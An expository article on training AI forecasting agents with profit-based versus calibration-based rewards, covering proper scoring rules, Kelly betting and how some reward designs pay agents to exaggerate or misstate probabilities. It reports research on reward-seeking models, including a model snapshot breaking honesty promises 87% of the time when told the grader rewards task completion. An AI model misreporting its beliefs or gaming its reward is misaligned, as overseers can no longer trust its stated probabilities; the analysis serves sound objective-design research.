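# Profit or Calibration as the Training Objective: Effects on Risk-Taking and Honest Belief in AI Agents

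## Beliefs, reports and stakes: the two kinds of objective

An AI system that forecasts events, such as a language model estimating the chance that a bill becomes law, can learn from two kinds of reward. A calibration-based objective scores the system's stated probabilities against actual outcomes. A wealth-based objective measures the money the system wins or loses by betting at market prices. Both reward knowing more about the future. But under a wealth-based objective, an agent earns money only by disagreeing with the market, so it might learn to disagree for its own sake, to gamble, or to state and trade on probabilities it does not believe.

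### Contracts and prices

The basic bet in a prediction market is a binary contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange in the United States, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, list such contracts on elections, sports and economic figures. Traders buy and sell the contracts among themselves, so the price moves between $0 and $1. Someone who pays 50 cents breaks even if the event happens half the time, so people read that price as a probability of 0.5.

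In the example used from here on, an agent believes an event has probability 0.6 and the contract costs 0.5. The difference of 0.1 is the agent's edge.

A prediction market price is only an approximate probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) showed in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that the price equals traders' average belief if their beliefs are unrelated to their wealth and each values money logarithmically, so that an extra dollar matters less to a richer trader. If traders are indifferent to risk, each bets everything, and a price of 33 cents is the 67th percentile of their beliefs, not the average. When traders are cautious to a more ordinary degree and their beliefs are moderately spread out, the price is usually within a percentage point of the average belief.

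The average belief can also be wrong. Bettors have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for this bias in Polymarket's trading records. When they pooled all the money spent, purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar, though the margin of error includes zero. When they grouped related contracts by event and weighted events equally, the same purchases gained 4 cents per dollar. A price is therefore a good first estimate, but it can be wrong, and even the direction of the errors can depend on how the trades are weighted.

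### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance should happen. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). After grouping forecasts with similar probabilities, one finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

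A proper scoring rule rewards a stated probability so that a forecaster maximizes its expected reward by stating its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if stating anything else gives a lower expected reward. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misstating their beliefs. He proposed the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, so the negative of the score serves as a reward.

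Why honesty wins under this rule takes two lines. Let $b$ be the belief, $r$ the report, and $y$ the outcome, 1 or 0. The reward is $-(r-y)^2$, and its expected value, as the agent sees it, is

$$E(r) = -b(1-r)^2 - (1-b)r^2.$$

Differentiating with respect to the report gives

$$E'(r) = 2b(1-r) - 2(1-b)r = 2(b-r).$$

The slope is positive while the report lies below the belief and negative once it lies above, so the unique best report is $r=b$. With a belief of 0.6, reporting 0.6 scores $-0.24$ on average, copying the market's 0.5 scores $-0.25$, reporting 0.9 scores $-0.33$, and claiming certainty scores $-0.40$. The average score is nearly flat around its maximum, so moving the report 0.1 away from the belief lowers it by only 0.01. An agent that learns from noisy outcomes will therefore get a much weaker training signal against small misstatements than against large ones.

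The log score, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Its expected value is $b\ln r + (1-b)\ln(1-r)$, with slope $b/r - (1-b)/(1-r)$, which is again zero at $r=b$. Unlike the Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1, the log penalty for a confident error grows without limit as the probability assigned to the actual outcome approaches zero.

Replacing the squared error with the absolute error, $-|r-y|$, makes the rule improper. The expected reward then has the constant slope $2b-1$, which is positive for a belief of 0.6, so the agent does best by reporting 1 and claiming a certainty it lacks. Counting only whether a forecast falls on the right side of one half gives a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes, because two forecasts on the same side get the same score. Yang, Mahns and colleagues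 (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, illustrate this with an event whose true probability is 0.6. A forecaster who says 0.6 and one who says 1 both make the right yes-or-no call 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

The algebra guarantees that the agent reports its belief honestly, even if that belief is poor. Over many events, however, the true frequency replaces $b$ in the formula, so the agent also gets more reward by improving its belief.

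A reward for calibration alone gives no credit for telling likelier events from less likely ones, which the Brier score also rewards. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a weather station can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The gap is large on real questions as well. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested language models on 965 questions about news events, of which 28.5% resolved to yes. A forecaster that answered 0.285 every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.204. The model they trained on the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.057 and a Brier score of 0.165, and the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186. The constant forecast therefore has the best ECE of the three but the worst Brier score.

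Using ECE as a reward would be worse than uninformative, because it pays for misstatement. In an example from Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, true probabilities lie scattered between one third and two thirds. A truthful forecaster states a different number each time, so every group contains a single event, and its error is at least a third. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. (Coarser groups soften the problem without removing it.)

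When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can also repair its record by misreporting later forecasts. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of fair coin flips followed by a run of events that are certain not to happen and then a run that are certain to happen. If the coins came up yes too often, the forecaster keeps forecasting 0.5 for some of the events it knows won't happen, until exactly half of its 0.5 forecasts have come true, and finishes with an ECE of zero. The paper proves that in this sequential setting no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can make truth-telling exactly optimal, though some come extremely close. For forecasts scored together as a batch, Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure that does make it exactly optimal. The Brier and log scores don't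 have this problem, because they reward honest forecasts in every round. A "calibration-based objective" therefore means a reward from a proper scoring rule, not a reward for low ECE.

### Money as the reward

The simplest wealth-based objective is profit. One contract bought at price $q$ yields $y-q$, so the agent in the example expects to make 0.6 − 0.5, or 10 cents. Return is profit divided by the price paid, here an expected 20 cents per dollar. The division matters most for cheap contracts. In the case Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe use, a buyer who paid 8 cents for a contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election gained 92 cents, a return of 1,150%. If Trump had lost, the buyer would have lost the full 8 cents, a return of −100%. A third objective is the growth of log wealth, which treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite changes.

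What these have in common is that a stated probability affects the reward only through the trade it leads to. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with the same price and true probability as above, in which the forecaster says 0.9. Its expected Brier score is 0.33 against the market's 0.25, so it is plainly the worse forecaster. It still buys the contract, and it makes the same expected ten cents as someone who had said 0.6. Being on the right side of the price was enough. (A market scoring rule, an automated market maker that pays traders by a proper score, restores the link between accuracy and payment; the order books of Kalshi and Polymarket have no such rule built in.)

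How much to buy depends on risk attitude, which is how an agent with fixed beliefs weighs expected gain against the spread of outcomes. Economists describe risk attitude with a utility curve, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. Suppose an agent with $100 can put $20 on a contract priced at 0.5 and end with either $120 or $80. If it believes its chance of winning is 0.5, the bet leaves its expected wealth at $100.

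- With a concave curve, such as the logarithm, the agent is risk-averse and declines: the gamble is worth as much to it as about $98 for certain.
- With a linear curve it is risk-neutral and does not care either way.
- With a convex curve, such as the square of wealth, it accepts. It would go on accepting down to a belief of 0.45. At a belief of 0.46 it expects to lose $1.60 and buys regardless.

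With the belief back at 0.6, the formulas of Wolfers and Zitzewitz imply that a logarithmic trader with $100 spends $20 (the Kelly stake), while a risk-neutral or risk-loving trader spends the full $100. The beliefs are identical but one stake is five times the other, so choosing among wealth-based objectives also means choosing a risk attitude. Average dollar profit is linear in wealth, and without a limit on bets, an agent maximising it stakes everything on any positive edge, here with a 40% chance of ruin each time. Log wealth is concave, which leads to smaller stakes.

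### Three suspected distortions

An agent's belief is the probability it actually holds, its report is the probability it states, and its stake is the amount it risks. Outsiders see only the report and the stake, and the same stake can come from different beliefs. An agent that spends $20 at a price of 0.5 may believe 0.6 and be cautious, believe 0.51 and be risk-neutral under a $20 limit, or believe 0.46 and like gambling. A proper score rewards the agent according to its report, regardless of its stake. A pure profit objective rewards it only through its stake, so it loses nothing by stating an arbitrary probability beside its order.

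Three suspicions attach to training on money:

- **Contrarianism** is moving a report or a position further from the market price than the agent's evidence warrants. If the evidence supports 0.6 and the price is 0.5, a report of 0.75 is contrarian.
- **Variance-seeking** is preferring a wider spread of outcomes at equal or lower expected gain. The agent with the squared-wealth curve does this, and its beliefs may be perfectly accurate.
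- **Strategic misreporting** is stating, or trading as if one held, a probability other than one's belief because doing so pays. An agent rewarded by absolute error that believes 0.6 and says 1 is an instance, and no market need be involved.

A report can be both contrarian and strategic. For example, an agent that believes the probability is 0.6 might report 0.75 because its objective rewards bold reports. If the agent instead believes 0.75 because it has read too much into its evidence, the same report is sincere, so it is contrarian but not strategic.

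Disagreeing with the market price is not by itself evidence of contrarianism, because every trader who profits by forecasting disagrees with some prices. Some of that disagreement rests on well-documented pricing errors. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices of political contracts stay too close to 50%. As an illustration, correcting only for this compression turns a price of 70 cents a week before resolution into a probability of roughly 83%, so a forecaster who says 0.83 differs from the market by about the right amount. Weather contracts have the opposite error close to resolution, when their prices are too extreme. To judge an agent's disagreement, evaluators can compare its forecasts with outcomes at a given market price, such as all the cases in which the agent forecast 0.6 and the price was 0.5. If about 60%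 of those events happened, the disagreement was sound, but if only 52% did, the agent moved too far from the price.

### From reward to behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, using a score. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Turtel and colleagues used a variant with eight answers per question. For example, a model might produce three forecasts, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, for events that happen 60% of the time, and receive the Brier reward. When the event happens, 0.9 scores best and training strengthens it, even though it is the furthest from the true probability. When the event doesn't happen, 0.9 scores 0.34 below the group average. Weighted over both outcomes, the forecasts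 score $+0.02$, $+0.03$ and $-0.06$ relative to the average, so 0.6 gains most, but only slightly more than 0.5. If the reward is instead the profit on a single contract priced at 0.5, the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 both lead to a purchase and always earn the same amount, so the reward does not distinguish between them.

Training on a reward selects behaviour, and it need not make the agent want the reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for binning rubbish may develop a habit of binning rubbish without caring about the reward signal, because selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) argues more generally that a model that pursues reward, a model that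 earns reward as a means to another long-term goal, and a model with a collection of narrow habits can all score equally well in training. An agent trained on trading profit might therefore end up caring about money, or it might have a habit of buying whatever looks underpriced.

There is recent evidence that some models come to track the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, then trained copies of each on documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. A late snapshot broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reward-seeking can evidently grow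 during training, although the researchers treat it as a property of a model in a given setting, not a fixed trait. A forecaster with a habit of honest reporting would stay honest in a setting that rewards exaggeration, whereas one whose honesty depended on the score would not.

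## Theory: what a bettor learns from maximizing wealth

Among the wealth-based objectives, growth of log wealth is the closest to a proper scoring rule, and under one condition it is a proper scoring rule. The result goes back to *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), which describes a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before they become public. The teams are evenly matched, and the gambler can still bet at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler stakes everything and doubles the money each time, but if it is right only 60% of the time, staking everything soon leads to bankruptcy. Kelly asked what fraction of their capital the gambler should bet to make it grow fastest.

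### The Kelly stake

Let $p$ be the agent's belief (the $b$ of the Brier formula above), $q$ the price of the contract and $f$ the fraction of wealth staked. An agent with wealth $W$ buys $fW/q$ contracts. Its wealth becomes $W(1-f+f/q)$ if the event happens and $W(1-f)$ if it doesn't, so the expected growth of log wealth is

$$G(f) = p\ln\left(1-f+\frac{f}{q}\right) + (1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

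$$\frac{p(1-q)}{q+f(1-q)} = \frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

After cross-multiplying, the terms in $f$ collect into $f(1-q)$ and the rest into $p-q$. The best stake is therefore

$$f^* = \frac{p-q}{1-q}.$$

With a belief of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, the stake is 20% of wealth, the same as the logarithmic trader's in the previous section. An agent whose belief $p$ is below the price $q$ buys the opposite contract at $1-q$ and stakes $(q-p)/q$. An edge of 0.1 leads to very different stakes at different prices. An agent that believes 0.9 when the price is 0.8 should stake half its wealth, but one that believes 0.2 when the price is 0.1 should stake only 11%, because that bet usually loses.

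### Growth as a gap between two log scores

With a bet of $f^*$, the agent's wealth is multiplied by $p/q$ if the event happens and by $(1-p)/(1-q)$ if it doesn't, as *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows. In the example, these factors are 1.2 and 0.8. The change in log wealth is then the log of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, minus the log of that outcome's price. This is the agent's log score minus the score the market would have received if its price had been a forecast. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the same result for a gambler and a bookmaker.

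If the event's true probability is $t$, average growth per bet is

$$G = t\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-t)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} = \mathrm{KL}(t,q) - \mathrm{KL}(t,p).$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(t,x) = t\ln\frac{t}{x} + (1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-x}$. It measures how far a forecast $x$ is from the truth $t$ and is zero only when they are equal. So a Kelly bettor's wealth grows in the long run only if its probabilities are closer to the truth than the prices are, as *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) explains. If the agent's 0.6 is correct, growth is about 0.020 per bet, and its wealth doubles roughly every 34 bets. In bits, growth is 0.029 per bet, which equals the rate at which Kelly's wire, right 60% of the time, transmits information.

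The price appears only in $\mathrm{KL}(t,q)$, which the agent cannot change, so the belief that maximizes growth is the true probability at any price. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) makes the same point by noting that the log-wealth increment is the log score plus a constant. Log wealth is therefore effectively a calibration-based objective, as long as the agent uses the Kelly formula to set its stakes from its beliefs.

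Kelly remarked that such a gambler "ignores the posted odds". The agent can indeed build its position without looking at the price, even though the price appears in the formula for the stake. Suppose it has $100 and believes yes is 60% likely, so it puts $60 on yes and $40 on no. At a price of 50 cents, it then holds 120 yes contracts and 80 no contracts, and ends with either $120 or $80. A yes contract and a no contract together always pay $1, so the 80 pairs are equivalent to $80 in cash, and the remaining 40 yes contracts are a $20 bet on yes.

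The difference from simple profit is clearest for the forecaster in the previous section who said 0.9 when the true probability was 0.6 and the price was 0.5. On a single contract, it would make ten cents on average, the same as an accurate forecaster. As a Kelly bettor, it would stake 80% of its wealth, and its log wealth would change by an average of −0.29 per bet. In a typical run, it would lose about a quarter of its wealth with each bet.

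Trading costs weaken the result. Kelly considered a racetrack that keeps a share of the bets, so bets that cancel out lose money and the gambler has to hold some cash back. Suppose yes and no contracts each cost 52 cents. An agent that puts the probability of yes between 0.48 and 0.52 should then buy nothing. Every belief in that range leaves its wealth unchanged, so the objective is still proper but no longer strictly proper.

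### Average wealth and typical wealth

An agent that maximizes expected wealth instead of expected log wealth stakes everything on any positive edge. At a belief of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, this multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 per bet, or about 6.2 over ten bets. But the agent survives ten bets with probability $0.6^{10}$, about 0.6%, so out of a thousand such agents, about six would end up with 1,024 times their starting wealth and the rest with nothing. Kelly pointed out that a gambler who kept betting this way would be "broke with probability one".

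The Kelly stake multiplies expected wealth by only 1.04 per bet, or 1.48 over ten bets. But a bettor with the most likely record, six wins and four losses, ends with 1.22 times its starting wealth, and nobody goes bankrupt.

Economists and physicists describe the gap as one between two averages. The ensemble average is taken across many bettors at one moment, and a few enormous winners can dominate it. The time average is a single bettor's growth rate over a long sequence of bets. The two differ when bettors reinvest their winnings, because gains and losses then multiply. Kelly used the logarithm because it turns this multiplication into addition, so the law of large numbers applies to the sum. He said explicitly that his choice had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues that Bernoulli unknowingly replaced the ensemble average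 with the time average when he assumed logarithmic utility in the eighteenth century.

The argument depends on reinvestment, and Kelly gave a case where it fails. If the gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and he may not bet his winnings, his gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. An agent that gets a fresh budget for every question in training is in the same position. Nothing about the bets discourages large stakes, so a designer who wants Kelly-like behaviour has to put the logarithm into the reward. People seem to respond to the distinction too. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants' choices fitted roughly linear utility when gains were added to their wealth and roughly logarithmic utility when gains multiplied it.

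### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that none of this gives an investor a reason to adopt the Kelly rule. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he granted that someone who maximizes the mean log of wealth will, with probability approaching one, end up richer than someone who follows their "own tastes for risk". But he argued that the second investor may still prefer their own gamble because the unlikely outcomes matter enough to them. Log utility is one preference among many, and for an investor with a different one, the Kelly rule can give lower expected utility even if it usually leaves them richer.

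Ziemba (2016) concedes most of this in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, a defence of Kelly betting. The paper describes a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an expected gain of 14% on the money staked, repeated 1,000 times from a starting wealth of 1,000. The median Kelly bettor finished with 17,269, but the unluckiest finished with 18, and 130 of the 1,000 did not come out ahead. With half the Kelly stake, the median was 8,043, the worst result was 145, and 46 did not come out ahead. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* found that the "long run" can also be very long, particularly for risky bets. In the running example, the agent has about an 18% chance of being behind after 100 bets, even though its belief is exactly right.

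A narrower claim, which Ziemba takes from Harry Markowitz, still holds. With probability one, the log bettor will eventually be ahead of a bettor using any other fixed rule with lower expected log growth, and will stay ahead. That can reasonably be called doing better in the long run, but an investor with a finite life can't use it to decide what to do. Kelly made a similar point in 1956, when he wrote that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how much the gambler values a fortune relative to being broke.

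The designer of a training objective chooses the utility curve, so it matters whether that curve keeps stakes in line with beliefs. Among the standard curves, only the logarithm does. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) studies investors with constant relative risk aversion, who prefer to stake the same fraction of their wealth whether they are rich or poor. Over a long horizon, each of them chooses the portfolio that a Kelly investor with a distorted belief would choose. Investors less cautious than a Kelly investor act as if lucky histories were more common than they are, and more cautious investors act as if unlucky histories were.

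For a single binary contract the distortion is easy to calculate. Let $\eta$ be the investor's degree of risk aversion, with $\eta=1$ for the logarithm and $\eta=0$ for risk neutrality. The best stake makes the ratio of wealth after a win to wealth after a loss equal to

$$\left(\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}\right)^{1/\eta}.$$

In the running example, the agent's belief is 0.6 and the expression in brackets is 1.5. If the agent values money by its square root ($\eta=\tfrac12$), squaring the expression gives 2.25, and the agent stakes 38% of its wealth, as a Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.69 would. If it has the more cautious utility $-1/W$ ($\eta=2$), taking the square root gives 1.22, and it stakes 10%, as a Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.55 would. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the belief implied by the agent's stake approaches certainty.

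### The cost of overconfidence

Suppose the agent believes the probability is 0.6 but the true probability is 0.55. The agent still has an edge over the price of 0.5, but only half as large as it believes. It stakes 20% of its wealth, and its growth is $0.55\ln 1.2 + 0.45\ln 0.8$, or −0.0001 per bet. The belief and the price are almost equally far from the truth, so the two KL terms nearly cancel. Halving the stake to 10%, the Kelly stake for a belief of 0.55, raises growth to 0.005 per bet, the maximum for any stake.

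The table gives the results of 100 bets at a price of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.55, starting from 100 dollars.

| Belief | Kelly stake | Growth per bet | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 5% | 0.0038 | 146 | 165 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.0050 | 165 | 270 |
| 0.60 | 20% | −0.0001 | 99 | 724 |
| 0.65 | 30% | −0.0162 | 20 | 1,922 |
| 1.00 | 100% | ruin | 0 | about 1.4 million |

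Median wealth is highest when an agent's beliefs are accurate, but average wealth keeps rising as the agent becomes more overconfident. A designer who selected agents by average final wealth, over enough runs to measure it, would therefore select agents that are certain every bet they buy will win.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) uses a simple approximation for bets near even odds. If the true probability exceeds one half by $\delta$, staking a fraction $f$ of wealth gives growth of about $2f\delta - f^2/2$. This parabola peaks at a stake of $2\delta$ and returns to zero at $4\delta$. A bettor who believes the edge is twice its true size, and stakes accordingly, therefore gets no growth, and staking any more loses money. Staking too little does much less harm, since half the ideal stake keeps three quarters of the growth. Meister (2024),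 in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, likewise finds that the loss rises with the square of the error in the stake.

Overbetting can hurt an agent even if it isn't overconfident on average. Suppose its estimates are right on average but scatter around the truth with standard deviation $\sigma$, and it bets on whichever side looks underpriced. Averaging the approximation over these errors gives growth of $2(\delta^2-\sigma^2)$. With a true edge of 0.05 and a typical error of 0.05, the agent has zero expected growth. It overbets when its error exaggerates the edge, and those losses cancel its gains from other bets.

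A record of bets can reveal that an agent overestimates its edge. An agent that assigns an event a probability of 0.6 when the price is 0.5 expects growth of 0.020 per bet, but if the true probability is 0.55, its wealth will stay roughly flat. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (Williams, 2026) compares expected and actual growth for statistical models of mouse neurons, treating each model as a bettor against a simple baseline. For a neuron that barely responded to the direction of the animal's head, the model's predictions implied that its wealth would rise slightly, but on new data it drifted slightly down because the edge the model had learned from the training data didn't exist.

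### Betting a fraction of Kelly

Gamblers and investors who know that their estimates are unreliable often stake a fixed fraction $c$ of the Kelly amount, commonly half. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full Kelly amount on a different belief. The proof is one line:

$$c\,\frac{p-q}{1-q} = \frac{cp+(1-c)q-q}{1-q} = \frac{p'-q}{1-q}, \qquad p' = cp+(1-c)q.$$

The revised belief $p'$ is a weighted average of the agent's own probability and the market price, with weight $c$ on the agent's probability. For example, at a price of 0.5, a half-Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.6 places the same bet as a full-Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.55.

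Under a standard Bayesian model, the weight $c$ is the agent's share of the total evidence. If the agent's belief rests on 20 comparable past cases and it assumes the market has seen another 60, then $c$ is 20/80, or one quarter, and the agent should act on a probability of 0.525. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the best Kelly fraction as $s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the true edges and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the estimation errors. When the two variances are equal, the best fraction is one half. If the edges and errors are both typically 0.05 in size, half Kelly earns about 0.0025 per bet near even odds, whereas full Kelly on the raw estimates earns nothing.

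An agent should correct for uncertainty in its estimates only once. If it moves its estimate towards the price and then also halves its stake because the estimate is uncertain, it counts the same uncertainty twice. It will be safe, but its wealth will grow more slowly than it could.

From outside, caution and deference to the market look identical. Several agents would stake $10 out of $100 at a price of 50 cents:

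- one that believes 0.6 and halves its stakes because it dislikes large swings;
- one whose own evidence points to 0.6, but which gives the price equal weight and so believes 0.55;
- one that believes 0.6 and has the cautious utility curve described above.

The agents will make the same trades and have the same wealth whatever happens, so only an honest report of their beliefs can tell them apart. If asked for a probability, the deferential agent would say 0.55 and the cautious ones would say 0.6.

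How much an agent should defer is something it can learn. Beygelzimer and colleagues propose treating the agent's own judgement and the market as two advisers and shifting weight towards whichever has done better. One way to picture this is to keep $50 in cash, which is what full agreement with the market amounts to, and bet the other $50 at full Kelly on the agent's own beliefs, never moving money between the two. If the agent is worse than the market, it loses at most half its wealth. If it is better, the second pot outgrows the first and the effective fraction rises towards one. Starting with a good deal of deference is sensible: in an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. (When every trader bets by the Kelly formula, the market price is itself an average of beliefs, weighted by wealth.)

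### Log wealth as a training reward

The effect of training on log wealth depends mainly on who sets the stake. In the simplest case, the model only states a probability, and the training environment places the full Kelly stake for it. The reward is then the model's log score minus the market's. Under GRPO, every sampled answer to a question is scored against the same price, so subtracting the group average removes the market's score and leaves exactly the training signal from the log score. If the model sees the price, its best report combines the price with its own evidence. In the overconfidence example, that report is 0.55, and saying 0.6 to stand out from the market lowers the model's reward.

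The signal is weak, however. The 10% and 20% stakes in that example differ by 0.005 in average growth, but chance variation in a single bet is about twenty times larger. It takes roughly 1,600 independent bets for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A model could therefore remain overconfident about its edge through a lot of training.

Small changes to the set-up can also remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose the environment, for safety, places only half the Kelly stake. A model that believes 0.6 at a price of 0.5 maximizes its expected growth by staking 20% of its wealth, so it should report 0.7. In general, if the model believes $p$, the price is $q$ and the environment places a fraction $c$ of the Kelly stake, the best report is $q+(p-q)/c$, up to the limits of 0 and 1. The model is therefore rewarded for exaggerating every disagreement with the market. An example in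 *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* has the same structure. The true probability is 0.5, the price is 0.3 and the bettor believes 0.7. At full Kelly the bettor's growth is zero, because it is as wrong as the market. At half Kelly its growth is 0.087, the highest possible, because the stake matches a belief of 0.5, the average of 0.7 and 0.3. Under such a rule, a forecaster that errs in the opposite direction to the market can do better than an accurate one.

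Rewarding dollar profit while keeping the Kelly formula is even worse. Expected profit then rises in proportion to the stake, so whenever the model believes a contract is underpriced, it does best by reporting a probability of 1.

Capping the penalty for a single bet can also lead the model to stake too much. A designer may want a cap because the log of zero is minus infinity. At a belief of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, staking everything has an expected reward of $0.6\ln 2$ minus 0.4 times the cap. If the cap is below about 0.99, roughly the penalty for losing 63% of one's wealth, this is more than the expected reward of the Kelly stake, and the model does best to bet everything.

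In the last case, the model chooses its own stakes. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) provides a sports-betting environment of this kind, where the reward is the change in log wealth. This reward favours the right stake, but a model can arrive at that stake through many combinations of belief and caution. A model that is overconfident by a factor of two and habitually halves its stakes earns as much as a calibrated one that bets the full Kelly amount. Like a pure profit reward, this reward does not correct a probability stated beside the bet, so the model can keep stating 0.6 for events that happen 55% of the time.

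## Theory: when profit pays for accuracy and when it pays for disagreement

Unlike log wealth, dollar profit does not penalize bets that are too large. Whether it rewards honest reporting depends on how the training environment turns a report into a bet and how the cost of the bet rises with its size.

### A bet at a fixed price

Suppose an agent with belief $p$ reports $r$, and the environment buys $r-q$ contracts at the price $q$. (If the report is below the price, the environment sells contracts instead, which is a bet on no.) The profit is $(r-q)(y-q)$, where $y$ is the outcome, and the agent expects

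$$(r-q)(p-q).$$

Under this rule, a larger disagreement with the market leads to a larger bet, and expected profit is a straight line in $r$ with slope $p-q$. An agent that thinks the contract is even slightly underpriced therefore does best to report 1, and one that thinks it is overpriced does best to report 0. With a belief of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, the honest report earns 0.01 on average, a report of 0.9 earns 0.04 and a report of 1 earns 0.05. At the same price, an agent with a belief of 0.51 would also do best to report 1.

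Training on this reward would push a model the same way. In the earlier GRPO example, a model forecast 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for events that happen 60% of the time, and the Brier reward was highest for 0.6. Under linear profit, these forecasts earn 0, 0.01 and 0.04, or −0.017, −0.007 and +0.023 relative to the group average. Training would therefore make 0.9 more likely and the accurate forecast, 0.6, less likely.

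The resulting reports are contrarian, and they are strategic if the agent's actual beliefs differ from what it reports. The agent accepts a wider spread of outcomes only in return for a higher expected gain, so the reports are not a sign of variance-seeking.

If the environment always trades one contract, an agent gains nothing by exaggerating, because every report on the same side of the price earns the same profit. This reward is proper but not strictly proper, and an observer learns only whether the agent's belief is above or below the price.

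A one-contract bet can reveal the whole belief if the agent doesn't know the price in advance. Suppose the agent commits to a report, and the environment then draws a price at random between 0 and 1 and buys one contract if the price is below the report. Averaged over all possible prices, the profit is

$$\int_0^r (y-q)\,dq = ry - \frac{r^2}{2}.$$

The slope of expected profit with respect to the report $r$ is $p-r$, where $p$ is the probability the agent believes, so the honest report is the unique best one. This argument assumes that prices carry no information about the outcome. Real market prices do carry such information, so they can't simply replace the random ones.

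### Charging for price impact

Exaggeration also stops paying if larger orders cost more per contract. Suppose the price rises steadily as the agent buys, so that an order for $r-q$ contracts moves it from $q$ to $r$. The agent pays the average of the two prices, which costs it $(r-q)^2/2$ more than buying everything at $q$. Its profit is then

$$(r-q)(y-q) - \frac{(r-q)^2}{2} = \frac{(q-y)^2-(r-y)^2}{2}.$$

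The right-hand side is half the amount by which the agent's Brier score improves on the price's. (Factoring the difference of squares gives $(r-q)(2y-q-r)/2$, which expands to the left-hand side.) The agent can't change the price's score, so it does best by reporting its belief. In the running example, a report of 0.6 earns 0.005 on average, a report of 0.7 breaks even and a report of 0.9 loses 0.04.

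The charge has to be the right size, however. If it is $k$ times that size, the best report is $q+(p-q)/k$. When $q=0.5$, an agent that believes the probability is 0.6 should report 0.7 if the charge is halved and 0.55 if it is doubled. An environment that places only a fraction of the Kelly stake produces a distortion of the same form.

### Hanson's market scoring rules

The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker that applies the right charge. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) starts from a weakness of ordinary betting markets, which need several people willing to bet on the same event at the same time. If everyone knows that only one person has information about an event, nobody will bet against that person. A scoring rule can pay a lone expert for a forecast, but paying several experts this way produces several forecasts and no agreed way to combine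 them.

Hanson's solution is a scoring rule that people use in turn. The market price is the latest report, and anyone can replace it and receive the new report's score minus the old one's. Traders can't change the previous report, so subtracting its score leaves honesty optimal. They expect to gain only when they disagree with the current price, and repeating it earns nothing whatever the outcome. Because the payment can be negative, traders have to show they can cover their largest possible loss, for instance with a deposit. The intermediate scores cancel across all the payments, so the market's sponsor pays only the last report's score minus the first's.

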